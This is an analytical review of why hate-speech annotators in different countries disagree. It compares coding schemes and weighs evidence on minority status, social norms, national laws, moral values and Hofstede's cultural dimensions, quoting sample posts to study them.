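*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on toxic comments and divides disagreement into two kinds. Reducible disagreement shrinks as annotators get more context, expertise or time, while irreducible disagreement stays the same because people with the same information hold different opinions.

Two annotators may give the same label for different reasons, so the label alone isn't enough to tell why they disagree with others. One may not know that a word is a slur, while the other knows the word and considers it harmless banter. A note about the word may change the first annotator's label but probably won't change the second's.

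Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement into four groups: differences between annotators, problems with the comment, unclear instructions, and randomness. They did not code a set of comments themselves, so they have no percentages for each cause to compare with Bui's or Lee's. They also deliberately let subtypes overlap. Counterspeech, a reply that argues against someone else's abuse, falls under unclear instructions but overlaps with comments that quote toxic material. This overlap is realistic, but simple percentages cannot be calculated unless coders can assign several causes to a comment.

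Culture fits in more than one place in this taxonomy. Zhang and colleagues discuss nationality mainly as a recruitment problem. A research team may fail to find annotators with the cultural knowledge that a comment requires, which suggests that better recruitment would reduce the disagreement. But Zhang and colleagues also describe people whose experiences lead them to different opinions without either being mistaken. A difference between Indian and American labels could come from missing cultural knowledge or from this kind of difference in opinion.

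Not every irreducible disagreement is worth preserving. Zhang and colleagues give the example of sports fans who call an insult toxic when it targets their own team but not when it targets the opposing one. More information wouldn't remove this disagreement, but they describe it as a potentially undesirable kind of subjectivity. An equivalent case in hate speech would be an annotator who excuses attacks on a group they dislike. Even after a disagreement has been classified as cultural or irreducible, the designers of a moderation system still have to decide whether the system should respect it.

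### Matching the categories

The three schemes correspond only roughly. Each row of the table gives a reason why the panels of two countries might choose different labels.

| Reason | Bui's themes | Sandri's categories | Zhang's headings | Would more information help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They judge the harm to a group differently | Minority sensitivity; social norms | Subjectivity | Differences between annotators | Mostly not |
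| One panel lacks background knowledge | History and politics; non-existing stereotypes | Missing information | Differences between annotators, or unclear instructions if context is missing | Often |
| The text has several possible meanings | No separate theme | Ambiguity | Problems with the comment | Sometimes |
| The translation changes the meaning | Language error | No category | No category | Yes, a better translation |
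| They interpret the definition differently | No separate theme | No category | Unclear instructions | Yes, more precise rules |
| Someone votes carelessly, or one vote tips the majority | Annotation ambiguity | Sloppy annotation, if the error is obvious | Randomness | No, but more votes would |

The studies define "ambiguity" differently. Sandri and colleagues use it for a text with several possible meanings. Bui and colleagues use "annotation ambiguity" as a residual theme for noise and individual preference, which is closer to what Sandri's team calls sloppy annotation and subjectivity. Bui's 10.3% for memes and Lee's 44.3% for posts therefore measure different things and can't be used to compare how ambiguous memes and posts are.

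Only Zhang and colleagues have a category for unclear instructions, and its absence from the other two schemes is a gap. When annotators in two countries interpret "demeaning" in the UN definition differently, Bui's coders would probably record a difference in social norms, and Lee's would look for a cause in the post.

One of Lee's examples shows how much the choice of scheme matters. A commenter in the Singaporean collection asks whether married men go to church for gay sex now that Section 377A, the law that made sex between men a crime in Singapore, has been repealed. Lee's team coded the reason for the disagreement as missing information (subtype "not complete") because the reader needs to know about the law. Another coder using the same guidelines could reasonably have chosen ambiguity, since the post is a rhetorical question and possibly sarcastic.

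Under Bui's scheme, the code would depend on the reason a bicultural annotator wrote. The coder would choose historical and political context if the annotator wrote that foreigners don't know the law, social norms if they wrote that attitudes to homosexuality differ, and minority sensitivity if they wrote that one country sees gay men as more in need of protection. All three reasons could be true at once. Under Zhang's approach, the researchers would have to tell the annotators about Section 377A and ask them to label the post again. The disagreement was reducible if the labels then matched, but if they still differed, missing knowledge was not the whole cause.

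### Why one team found culture and the other found sarcasm

Bui's team asked people who know both countries how they differ, so the answers were likely to be about the countries. Lee's team asked what in a post could make readers disagree, using categories designed for disagreements between individuals. None of these categories is called culture, so coders have to record cultural causes under other categories. Lee's team puts missing cultural knowledge under "not complete" and Singaporean or South African varieties of English under "ungrammatical". It counts analogies that people from other countries may not understand as ambiguity. Some of the 44.3% is therefore cultural in Bui's sense.

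The items also differed, because Bui's team had removed captions with wordplay, while Lee's posts include many jokes that depend on it. Lee's annotators all read English, and three of their five countries, Australia, the UK and the US, are culturally close. Even with identical coding, one would expect fewer cultural reasons for disagreement among them than between annotators in the US and India.

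Sarcasm is a property of the text, so it is the same whether the reader is in London or Singapore. It can explain why readers disagree about a post, but it can't by itself explain why most British annotators take it one way and most Singaporeans the other. Either the two groups differ in some respect, such as their familiarity with that style of humour or their opinion of its target, or the split is an accident of who was on the panels. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that sensitivity to sarcasm may depend on the topic and on the annotator's cultural background.

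The two results are compatible. Americans and Indians could label a sarcastic meme about immigrants differently both because its meaning is unclear and because they bring different assumptions to it. Lee's coders would record the first cause, and Bui's bicultural annotators would probably mention the second. Neither percentage shows how much disagreement would remain if researchers removed one of the causes.

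### What a better coding protocol would need

Annotators should explain their own labels, ideally straight after choosing them. Their reasons can be incomplete or made up afterwards, but they come from the people whose disagreement is being studied. Bicultural annotators would still be useful for checking translations and explaining references that foreign researchers miss. Several bicultural annotators should explain each item independently, so that researchers can measure how often they give the same reason.

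The protocol also needs control items. Researchers could include memes that two panels from the same country labeled differently, without telling the bicultural annotators which memes these are. If the annotators give cultural reasons for these disagreements as readily as for those between countries, the method can't distinguish cultural differences from chance. Researchers could also include posts on which the countries agree, to check whether features of the text explain disagreement. Sarcasm, for example, matters as a cause only if it is more common in disputed posts than in similar undisputed ones.

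At least two people who did not design the study should code the explanations without knowing which country each label came from. They would need written rules for difficult cases, such as deciding whether an explanation about women's clothing concerns a minority or a social norm. They should record features of the text separately from differences between readers, and allow several causes for each disagreement. The researchers should then publish how closely the coders agreed on each theme before any discussion.

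Coding can only suggest causes, so testing the most promising ones requires an experiment. Researchers could give half of the annotators in each country a short factual note about the history or slang in a meme and compare their labels with those of the other half. There is good reason to expect an effect, because Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which people changed their judgement of most comments after seeing more background context. If the note brought Indian and American labels closer together, the reduction would show how much of the gap was due to missing knowledge. The researchers could also ask the same people to label some borderline memes twice to estimate chance variation, a source of disagreement on which Zhang and colleagues found no existing work.

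All of this would require more memes and more countries. To estimate a theme's share of disagreements to within five percentage points, a study needs about 385 disagreements, even if every explanation is correct and each meme is independent. Collecting that many would take nearly 1,200 memes at the rate US and Indian annotators disagreed, and about 1,750 for pairs that disagree less often, such as the US and Germany.

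## Which groups are seen as vulnerable minorities

In a simplified model, an annotator who labels a joke about a group judges whom the joke targets, whether that group needs protection, and how harsh a joke about it must be to count as hate speech, perhaps all at once. The judgement about protection can differ between countries even when everyone understands the joke, because a minority in one country may be the majority in another. Bui and colleagues call this theme "sensitivity around minority groups". Together with social norms, it accounts for just over half of the disagreements they coded between the US and India.

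The UN definition covers groups whether or not they need protection, so a demeaning joke about white Americans or about Hindus in India can be hate speech. Some people still require the target to be a minority. One bicultural annotator in the meme study wrote that they would have voted "non-hate speech" for both countries and that interviewers "are not a protected minority."

Lee and colleagues included a similar test in their instructions, which describe offensive posts that are not hate speech as ones that target individuals and do "not target minorities". But their example of hate speech is a post about getting rid of liberals, who are not a minority in the usual sense. An annotator could reasonably follow either the wording or the example.

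### When a minority becomes the majority

A bicultural annotator explained one disagreement over a meme by writing that Americans could see it as mocking an immigrant or a person of colour, whereas in India "brown people are not a marginalized group". If this is right, annotators in both countries notice that the meme makes fun of a brown person. American annotators may label even a fairly mild joke "hate speech" because that person belongs to a minority in the US. In India, where nearly everyone belongs to the group, the same joke may seem to be about one man.

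The explanation is plausible, but it treats brown people in India as a single group. Under historical context, Bui's code list has a separate entry for colourism, which is prejudice against people with darker skin. An Indian who has experienced colourism might not find the meme harmless.

Reversals like this could affect much of the dataset. About 155 of the 300 memes use templates chosen for Christianity, white people, Asian people or one of the five nationalities, and each of these groups is the majority in at least one of the five countries. This count is rough because a caption can mock someone other than the group in the template's name. The low agreement on the nationality memes (69%) is consistent with such reversals.

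On about 62 of the 97 memes that divided the two countries, Indians objected and Americans did not. The "brown people" example illustrates the opposite pattern. Differences in minority status could explain some of the 62 too, since Christians are a majority in the US and a minority in India, but most of them probably need another explanation.

Only one of the theme's ten codes, "Minority Group is Majority Group in other Culture", directly describes a reversal. The other nine concern immigrants, women's rights, class, LGBTQ+ acceptance, racial profiling, perceptions of Arab, Indian and Black people, and attacks on a religion as a minority group. The list has no counts, so it doesn't show which codes mattered most.

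For several of these codes, a group's size explains little. Women are about half the population in both countries, and LGBTQ+ people are a minority in both. Transgender people are a minority in all five countries, yet annotators from different countries agreed least on the memes about them. Here, annotators more likely differ over how much protection a group deserves. That judgment is hard to separate from social norms, which Bui's team coded as another theme.

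### Recognising the target

Annotators can label a post as hateful toward a group only if they recognize that the post is about that group. The posts that Lee and colleagues gathered locally contain words such as "lebs", used in Australia for people of Lebanese descent, and "pinoy", used in Singapore for Filipinos. Readers need this kind of local knowledge to understand several of the posts they quote.

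| Post | Useful background | Labelled hate speech | Not labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint about "special treatment" for "abbos" | The word is a slur for Aboriginal Australians | Australia, UK, South Africa | Singapore, US |
| "Wow. Rainbow turned completely black" | South Africans call their country the "rainbow nation" | South Africa | Australia, UK, Singapore, US |
| A joke about why "they" planted trees in Harlem | Harlem is a historically Black area of New York, and the joke likens Black people to monkeys | Australia, UK, Singapore, US | South Africa |
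| A remark that a "pikey" has no business calling anyone uneducated | The word is a slur for Travellers | UK, Singapore, US, South Africa | Australia |
| A complaint that Malays act "holier than thou" | Malays are a mostly Muslim minority in Singapore | Australia, UK | Singapore |

Missing knowledge is a good explanation for the first two rows. An American who has never seen the word "abbos" may not realise that the post refers to Aboriginal people. Annotators who did not understand a post could choose "I don't know", but Americans did so on only 2.7% of the Australian posts, compared with 8.4% for South Africans. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Americans, all experienced crowdworkers, may have avoided that answer. Some probably voted "non-hate" on posts they did not understand.

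The "pikey" post fits less well, because Singaporeans and Americans are unlikely to know the word better than Australians do. They may have been able to tell from the sentence, which ridicules "a pikey" for calling someone uneducated, that the writer looks down on a type of person, even without knowing which type. The Australian label could also depend on which annotators happened to be on the panel.

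Knowing a group well does not always make annotators stricter. The Singaporean panel presumably understood the post about Malays best, and did not label it as hate speech. Its members may have recognised an everyday complaint that outsiders took too seriously, and they may also have shared it. Nearly all Malays in Singapore are Muslim, but only about 5% of the Singaporean annotators were, so about three in four randomly drawn panels of five would have no Muslim member. The Singaporean label may therefore reflect what non-Malay Singaporeans think of Malays.

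Annotators can recognize some targeted groups without local knowledge. One British post asks how many of "all the immigrants" are going to go back home. The Australian and British panels labelled it as hate speech, but the American panel did not. All three surely knew who immigrants are, so unless the result is chance, they must have differed over how much protection immigrants need or how hostile the question is.

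### Which groups people attack in each country

Annotators may learn which groups are vulnerable partly from the abuse they see, which differs by country. In *Hate Knows No Boundaries*, Reichelmann, Hawdon and colleagues (2020) surveyed people aged 18 to 25 in six countries. Most had seen online hate in the previous three months, and the common targets differed between countries. However, the survey relies on what respondents recognised as hate, so if people in one country don't regard a group as vulnerable, they may see abuse of it and not report it.

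*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) presents XtremeSpeech, a dataset of 20,297 hostile passages that local fact-checkers collected from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Women made up 42% of the protected targets in Brazil, immigrants 44% in Germany, religious minorities 65% in India and large ethnic groups 45% in Kenya. Historically oppressed castes made up another 16% in India but barely appear in the German data.

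These shares don't show how common each target is in online hate overall, because thirteen fact-checkers, two to four per country, chose the passages themselves from different platforms. The Brazilians searched WhatsApp groups, for example, and the Indians used Facebook and Twitter. A different team might have found other targets. Reuters reports that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights studied four platforms in four EU countries and found that women were the main targets in every country. In the German part of XtremeSpeech, women made up only 7% of the targets.

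The fact-checkers also labelled each passage as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, and a colleague from the same country labelled some of the passages again. The two annotators agreed fairly well on whom a passage attacked (Cohen's kappa = 0.69) but poorly on how severe the attack was (0.23). For people with good local knowledge, identifying the target seems to be easier than judging severity.

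Kenya was a partial exception, with a kappa of 0.50 for targets. The two Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, who make up about 17% and 13% of the population and were in power at the time, were ethnic minorities. One thought they were because Kenyans often pit them against everyone else, while the other disagreed because of their size and political power. They settled the dispute by adding the category "large ethnic group", which became the most common Kenyan target.

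The new category also required them to reconsider how severe the passages were. The team defines exclusionary speech as speech that calls for excluding vulnerable groups, and speech counts as dangerous only if it targets historically disadvantaged groups. A passage's label could therefore depend on whether the group it targeted counted as vulnerable. Since two professionals from the same country disagreed about this, there is little reason to expect annotators from different countries to agree.

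Some groups are small minorities but have held power, as white Afrikaners did in South Africa under apartheid. The South African panel in CREHate, drawn from a pool that was 77% Black, labelled a post sneering at the morals of "rich Boers" as hate speech. The British and American panels did too, but the Australian panel did not. The South Africans may have thought that Afrikaners need protection, or they may have applied the definition of hate speech to every group.

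### Different targets within one country

The targets of hate speech can also vary between communities in the same country, as in Singapore. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, analysed comments from 2025 in English, Chinese and Malay, mostly from Singaporean pages on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. The language model Phi-4 searched 1.76 million comments that mentioned one of eleven groups and identified 3,323 as hateful.

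Hateful comments in English most often targeted Muslims, mainland Chinese nationals and LGBTQ+ people. Those in Chinese mostly targeted local and mainland Chinese people, and those in Malay mostly targeted religious groups and LGBTQ+ people. Language and target were modestly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.25, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The languages differed much less in the moral ideas behind the hate, such as purity and loyalty (V = 0.08).

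Phi-4's labels are somewhat uncertain. They agreed closely with a human's labels on a random sample of 89 comments (kappa = 0.91), but only moderately on 211 hard cases (0.42). Phi-4 also labeled the Chinese and Malay comments from machine translations. Nearly all of those comments came from Facebook, so some differences between languages may be differences between platforms. Ferrara found nearly the same pattern of targets with a second model, which makes an error specific to Phi-4 less likely.

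If these communities also differ in which groups they want to protect, a single Singaporean label hides that difference. None of the studies of targets tested this directly. Seeing frequent abuse of a group could make annotators more protective of it or make the abuse seem normal.

### Majorities as judges of harm to minorities

A country's majority may judge harm to its minorities poorly, and majority groups dominated the panels in the meme study. Of the 105 American annotators, 83% were white, 15% Black and 2% Asian. A random panel of five drawn at those rates would have no Black members about 44% of the time and a Black majority about 3% of the time. In India, where most of the annotators were Hindu, Muslims would form a majority on about 7% of panels.

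All 103 German annotators were white, and none was Muslim. No annotator in any of the five countries gave Judaism as their religion, although the dataset has 18 memes about Judaism. The US and German panels agreed closely on the religion memes, but almost everyone on them was Christian or not religious, so their agreement is weak evidence of how Muslims or Jews in either country would label the memes.

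Several studies have compared ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by non-members. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the US to rate machine-written posts about eight groups. Many posts were shown within an invented conversation. Three members and three non-members rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the targeted group. Members and non-members disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases.

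That percentage is less striking than it looks, because individual annotators agreed only modestly, with alphas from 0.30 to 0.47. Under a simple model with this level of agreement, two panels of three annotators drawn from the same pool would disagree on roughly 18% to 26% of posts. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence. Non-members rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, and rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did.

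Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become especially sensitive about some groups, so outsiders overestimate the harm. This fits the idea that annotators more readily label a post as hateful when it targets a group they regard as vulnerable. The added conversations reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, so a lack of context can't be the only cause of disagreement.

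Other studies found that members of the targeted group were stricter than non-members. *STAR* (2024) examined conversations in which people tried to make AI models break their rules. Members judged that the hate speech rule had been broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for non-members. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports a mild tendency in the same direction, though not for every group.

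Whether non-members see more or less harm in a post than members of the targeted group probably depends on the group, the material and the question. In *ModelCitizens*, non-members had to guess how a post would affect other people, and may have erred on the side of caution. A mostly white American panel could therefore be too strict about jokes concerning Black people and too lenient about jokes concerning Asians. The objection to majority panels still holds, and it bears on whether a platform should use a country's majority label at all, but it does not show that such panels always underestimate harm.

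Recruiting annotators from the targeted group would help, but members also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that simply comparing members with non-members hides this disagreement, especially over reclaimed slurs, which some members use among themselves in a friendly way. A panel of three or five members may miss much of that disagreement.

Indians who find the "brown people" meme harmless may do so because they belong to the group it jokes about, rather than because they belong to their country's majority. Comparing them with Indian Americans, who belong to the group but are a minority where they live, would help separate these explanations. If Indian Americans labelled such memes as other Americans do, minority status would probably be the more important factor. The existing meme data can't settle this, since only two of the 105 American annotators were Asian.

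## Social norms, law and moral values

Annotators can agree on who a joke targets and how vulnerable that group is, but still disagree about whether the joke is an attack. This is partly because societies differ in what they find insulting, whom people may mock and how rude they may be. Bui and colleagues call this theme "social norms and cultural values". It contains 16 of the 38 codes published in their study, more than any other theme. These codes include family structure, religion, nudity, politeness, police authority, free speech, diet and poverty.

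### The father who disciplines his children

Bui and colleagues publish only one example for this theme, about a father. A bicultural annotator said that American parents have to follow society's code of conduct towards their children, whereas in India "the father is the patriarch and can discipline the kids". The annotator also called the meme's statement "insulting to the father".

The comment doesn't make clear which country labelled the meme as hate speech, but the remark about an insult suggests India. If so, both panels probably understood that the meme was criticising a strict father. The Americans may have felt he had broken a rule that applies to all parents and was therefore a fair target. The Indians may have felt he was within his rights, so the meme insulted a man who deserved respect.

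An insult alone is not hate speech under the UN definition, which requires an attack on people "on the basis of who they are". An Indian annotator could count fatherhood as an "other identity factor", or take the father to represent Indian or Asian families. They could also ignore the identity requirement and choose "hate speech" because the meme is disrespectful. In that case, clearer instructions might make the two countries' labels more similar, but they would help much less if the annotators disagreed about whether the meme demeans Asian families.

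This is one person's explanation, and it attributes a single view of fatherhood to each country. Many Americans also believe that a father may discipline his children as he sees fit. The comment fits the wider pattern, since Indians objected and Americans did not on about 62 of the 97 memes that divided them. But respect for fathers can explain only disagreements over memes about fathers, and the codes have no published counts.

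### Religion, nudity, police and politeness

Some norms determine whether people see an insult at all. A meme of a half-dressed woman outside a temple may look merely silly where people are relaxed about nudity, but elsewhere it may seem to degrade both the woman and the faith. Similarly, a joke that someone secretly eats beef is trivial to most Americans, but many Hindus regard cows as sacred and could take the joke as a serious accusation.

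Other norms concern how much respect a target deserves. The UN page excludes speech about public officials, and being a police officer is not obviously an identity. But an annotator who believes people owe the police respect may label a crude attack on them as hate speech, while one who is used to protests against the police may see it as ordinary politics. The US and China agreed on only 61% of the political memes, which include 23 about the police and 21 about feminism. Bui and colleagues don't report agreement separately for each topic, so we can't tell which one caused the disagreement.

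Religion raises a similar problem. The UN page distinguishes believers from their beliefs, but someone whose faith is central to their family and community may find that distinction artificial and take a joke about a prophet as a joke about everyone who follows him.

Norms about politeness and free speech affect how bad a post must be before someone calls it hate speech. Two annotators may agree that a meme is demeaning, but one may reserve "hate speech" for extreme cases because the term implies that a platform should delete the post. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Jiang and colleagues (2021), which found that people in eight countries differed in how serious they considered harmful content.

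Some annotators may have judged whether a post should be allowed, although neither cross-country study of hate speech asked them to. If so, a strong attachment to free speech could be one reason why US annotators labelled the fewest memes as hate speech. Researchers could check this by asking separately whether a post demeans a group and whether a platform should remove it.

### What national laws prohibit

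People may learn what "hate speech" means partly from their country's laws, which differ a great deal. In *Matal v Tam* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule against registering disparaging trademarks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that speech demeaning people for their race, religion or similar traits "is hateful", but that the constitution protects it. Four justices signed his opinion, and the other four who took part agreed on this point, according to *Supreme Court unanimously reaffirms*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

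German law gives more weight to human dignity. *Revising section 130 of the criminal code*, by the German anti-discrimination organisation BUG, quotes the original wording of section 130, the main provision, which covered inciting hatred against "segments of the population" and attacking people's dignity by insulting or maliciously maligning such groups. Lawmakers later changed it because an EU decision required member states to protect individual members of a group as well. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the code, section 86a also bans the public use of symbols, slogans and greetings of certain unconstitutional organisations, such as the Nazi party, except for purposes such as art, teaching and news reporting.

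India's criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, replaced the Indian Penal Code (PRS India, *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita 2023*). Section 196 bans promoting enmity between groups, and names castes and language groups as well as religions and races (Devgan.in, *BNS Section 196*). Section 299 bans insulting a religion, with a penalty of up to three years in prison (LawX, *Section 299 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*).

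| Country | Rule | What it prohibits | Main difference from the UN definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | First Amendment | No general ban on hateful speech | Speech can be hateful and still lawful |
| Germany | Section 130 | Inciting hatred against part of the population, or maligning it, in a way that could disturb public peace | Demeaning words are not enough without a risk to public peace |
| Germany | Section 86a | Displaying symbols of certain banned organisations | The display need not attack anyone |
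| India | Section 196 | Promoting hatred or ill will between groups | Concerns relations between groups, not only an attack on one of them |
| India | Section 299 | Insulting a religion or its beliefs with malicious intent to outrage believers | Protects beliefs, which the UN page excludes |

The meme study suggests that law has a fairly weak influence on labels, at least when annotators have a definition in front of them. American and German annotators agreed more than any other pair, both overall and on every subject, even though simply applying their national laws should have led them to disagree often. German annotators labeled 59% of the memes as hate speech, compared with 51% for Americans, and the law could have contributed to that gap.

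India's law against religious insult has no visible effect on the results either. US and Indian annotators agreed on 74% of the religion memes, compared with 62% of the nationality memes. This is weaker evidence, because the religion memes don't cover Hinduism and the law applies only to insults made with malicious intent, which viewers can rarely judge from a meme.

Laws also differ in which groups they mention. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) broke down 493 definitions from laws, research papers, dictionaries, Wikipedia and online platforms' policies. In the 116 legal definitions, the five most common elements were race, religion, hate, nationality and ethnicity. Gender and sexual orientation were both in the top five in the research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia articles, but not in the laws.

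A definition that researchers borrow from elsewhere can therefore differ from local law. Korre and colleagues give the example of a dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets, built with an academic definition that includes gender and sexual orientation. The laws they compared from Syria, Jordan and Israel mention neither. The academic definition may still be right, since a law may leave a group unprotected because lawmakers share the prejudice against it. But an annotator from the region may be applying an unfamiliar rule. Platforms create a similar mismatch on a larger scale, because each translates the same policy for every country.

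### Judging the same tweets under three laws

In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of law matters. They took 100 English tweets about women or immigrants that crowdworkers had already labelled as hateful. A doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law read English versions of the Greek, Italian and UK laws and judged whether each tweet was open to prosecution under each country's law. They each spent about ten hours on the task.

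| Law | All three experts: prosecutable | Two of three | One of three | None | Average Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| UK | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

Most of the experts considered only 19 to 25 of the 100 tweets prosecutable, depending on the law. The legal threshold is thus far higher than the crowdworkers', mainly because the experts looked for incitement to violence. This is another reason not to treat a hate speech label as a judgement about what is illegal.

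The experts' individual judgements were "prosecutable" at similar rates under all three laws, 25% under Greek and Italian law and 23% under UK law. Experts applying the same law disagreed with each other much more, on 48 tweets under Greek law and 33 each under Italian and UK law. One tweet demanded mass deportation and used a hashtag about building a wall. Two experts saw no clear racial motive, but the third considered the political climate and the wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable.

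Two countries' laws can cover similar numbers of tweets without covering the same ones. Korre and colleagues report that Italian law omits gender, so it doesn't cover many tweets about women, and that UK law covers many attacks on immigrants that Greek and Italian law do not. Yet a majority of the experts found more tweets prosecutable under Italian law (25) than under UK law (19). If both findings are right, Italian law must also cover a fair number of tweets that UK law does not, but the paper doesn't identify them.

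With three experts and 100 tweets, the experiment is too small to show how much the laws differ in practice, but it does show that exact legal wording leaves plenty of room for judgement. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) found the same with German posts. It turns an EU decision on hate speech into a series of yes-or-no questions and uses German case law to define "inciting" as conduct that influences other people's emotions and intellect. Korre and colleagues report that its annotators agreed fairly well on the target group and the type of conduct (kappas of 0.52 to 0.70), but less on whether a post was punishable (0.33 to 0.43).

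### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

The D3CODE offensiveness ratings cover 21 countries, many more than the meme study or CREHate. Davani and colleagues grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 35 English comments from a set of 4,554, plus five harmless ones as attention checks. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had probably disagreed about them. Another 40% mention gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% express various moral sentiments.

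Raters in the Arab countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19, followed by those in Latin America, with 1.13. The lowest average was 0.80, in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). These averages imply that the five-point scale runs from 0 to 4. The highest and lowest regions differ by about 0.4 points, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the ratings from any two regions overlap heavily.

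With so many ratings, even small differences are statistically significant, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. The exceptions were Western Europe and North America; Oceania and the Sinosphere; and Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region (India and Singapore). Accounting for age, gender or social status barely changed the result.

The results by country in D3CODE only partly match those in the meme study. Indian raters were among the strictest in both, but Chinese raters gave the lowest ratings in D3CODE, even though Chinese annotators labelled the most memes as hate speech in the meme study.

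Half of the raters saw a definition of extremely offensive language, so the study can also test whether a definition reduces differences between regions. Davani and colleagues compared the regions with an F statistic, which is about 1 when groups differ only by chance. It was 18.95 among raters who did not see the definition and 15.22 among those who did. The researchers conclude that the definition reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

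An F of 15 means that differences clearly remained, but it is less certain that the definition reduced them. By a rough calculation, if the definition had no effect, two halves of the raters would still produce F values at least this far apart about 40% of the time. The definition also used words such as "rude" and "vulgar", which people can interpret according to local norms, as they can "demeaning" in the UN definition.

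### Moral values as an explanation

Davani and colleagues then asked whether moral values explain the differences between regions. After rating the comments, each person completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements and gives a score from 1 to 5 on six values:

- **Care:** avoiding physical and emotional harm to others.
- **Equality:** equal treatment and equal outcomes.
- **Proportionality:** rewards that match merit or contribution.
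- **Loyalty:** cooperating with one's own group and competing with others.
- **Authority:** deference to legitimate authorities and defence of traditions.
- **Purity:** avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups passes through a third factor. As an invented example for Care, suppose people in region A rate comments 0.4 points higher on average than people in region B, and score 0.5 points higher on Care. Suppose also that among people in the same region, each extra point of Care goes with a rating 0.14 points higher.

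indirect effect = difference in Care × effect of one point of Care = 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07

Care would then account for 0.07 of the 0.4 points, and the other 0.33 would need another explanation.

In the real data, the indirect effect was significant for Care (−0.034) and Purity (−0.007), but not for the other four values. Davani and colleagues take this to mean that regions where people care more about harm and purity are more sensitive to offensive language. The size of each effect is hard to interpret because a single figure summarises differences among eight regions, and its sign depends on how the model compares them. The pattern was reversed in the Sinosphere, where people with higher Care and Purity scores gave lower ratings.

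Regions differed much more in the values of Loyalty and Authority than in Care, but neither Loyalty nor Authority helped explain the ratings. A large cultural difference in a value therefore doesn't necessarily affect how people judge comments. Loyalty and Authority might matter more for memes about the police or the nation, which this study did not include.

Mediation analysis can't prove that values cause the ratings. Some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would make Care scores and offensiveness ratings rise together. But that would probably have affected all six values, and only two showed a significant effect. The order of the tasks may also have affected the answers, because people filled in the values questionnaire after reading dozens of unpleasant comments and may have been thinking more than usual about harm.

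### Country averages and individual values

Davani and colleagues also tested whether a person's own values matter more than the typical values of their country. They split each Care score into two parts:

person's score = country average + person's difference from that average

They then estimated how each part relates to the ratings. The table adds confidence intervals for the country averages, calculated from the published p-values.

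| Value | Effect of one point in the country average | Approximate 95% confidence interval | Effect of one point in the person's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 (p = 0.087) | −0.04 to 0.58 | 0.14 (p < 0.001) |
| Purity | 0.05 (p = 0.53) | −0.11 to 0.21 | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |

Because only the individual effects are significant, Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on individuals' moral values and not on the norms of their countries. These figures do not support that conclusion. The estimated effect of the country average is almost twice the individual effect for Care and equal to it for Purity. The country estimates are uncertain because they depend on only 21 averages, while the individual ones draw on thousands of people. The effect of a country's average Care score could be zero or four times the individual effect.

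Ratings vary far more between individuals within a country than between countries, but this doesn't show that a one-point difference in values matters less between two countries than between two citizens of the same country. People within a country can rate differently for reasons other than their values, including how they use the scale.

Raters' values can also affect how closely a detection tool's scores match their ratings. Davani and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that detects toxic comments, and found slightly closer agreement for people who scored high on Care. The tool's scores correlated most with ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. The simplest explanation is that the tool gives fairly high toxicity scores, which are closer to the ratings of strict raters, whatever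 their reasons for being strict.

### Hofstede's dimensions and cultural distance

Researchers can also compare countries using existing measures of culture. The best known come from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who began with surveys of IBM employees and gave each country a score on several dimensions:

- **Power distance:** how far people accept unequal power.
- **Uncertainty avoidance:** how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity.
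- **Individualism:** whether they put the individual or the group first.
- **Masculinity:** how much they value competition over cooperation, and how distinct gender roles are.
- **Long-term orientation:** how much they focus on the future.
- **Indulgence:** how freely they satisfy their desires.

In D3CODE, ratings were higher in countries that scored higher on uncertainty avoidance and individualism and lower on masculinity and long-term orientation. Power distance and indulgence were not significantly associated with the ratings.

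These results are difficult to trust. Six dimensions are a lot to test with 21 countries. The finding on individualism is also surprising, because the US is among the most individualist countries in Hofstede's data, and countries more similar to the US on a separate measure tended to give lower ratings. That tendency was significant only without the Chinese data. Davani and colleagues also describe femininity as stronger differentiation of gender roles, which is the opposite of what Hofstede meant, so it isn't clear how to interpret that result.

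Lee and colleagues used Hofstede's scores differently, to measure how far apart two countries are. The usual formula, which Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh introduced in 1988, uses his four original dimensions (the first four above):

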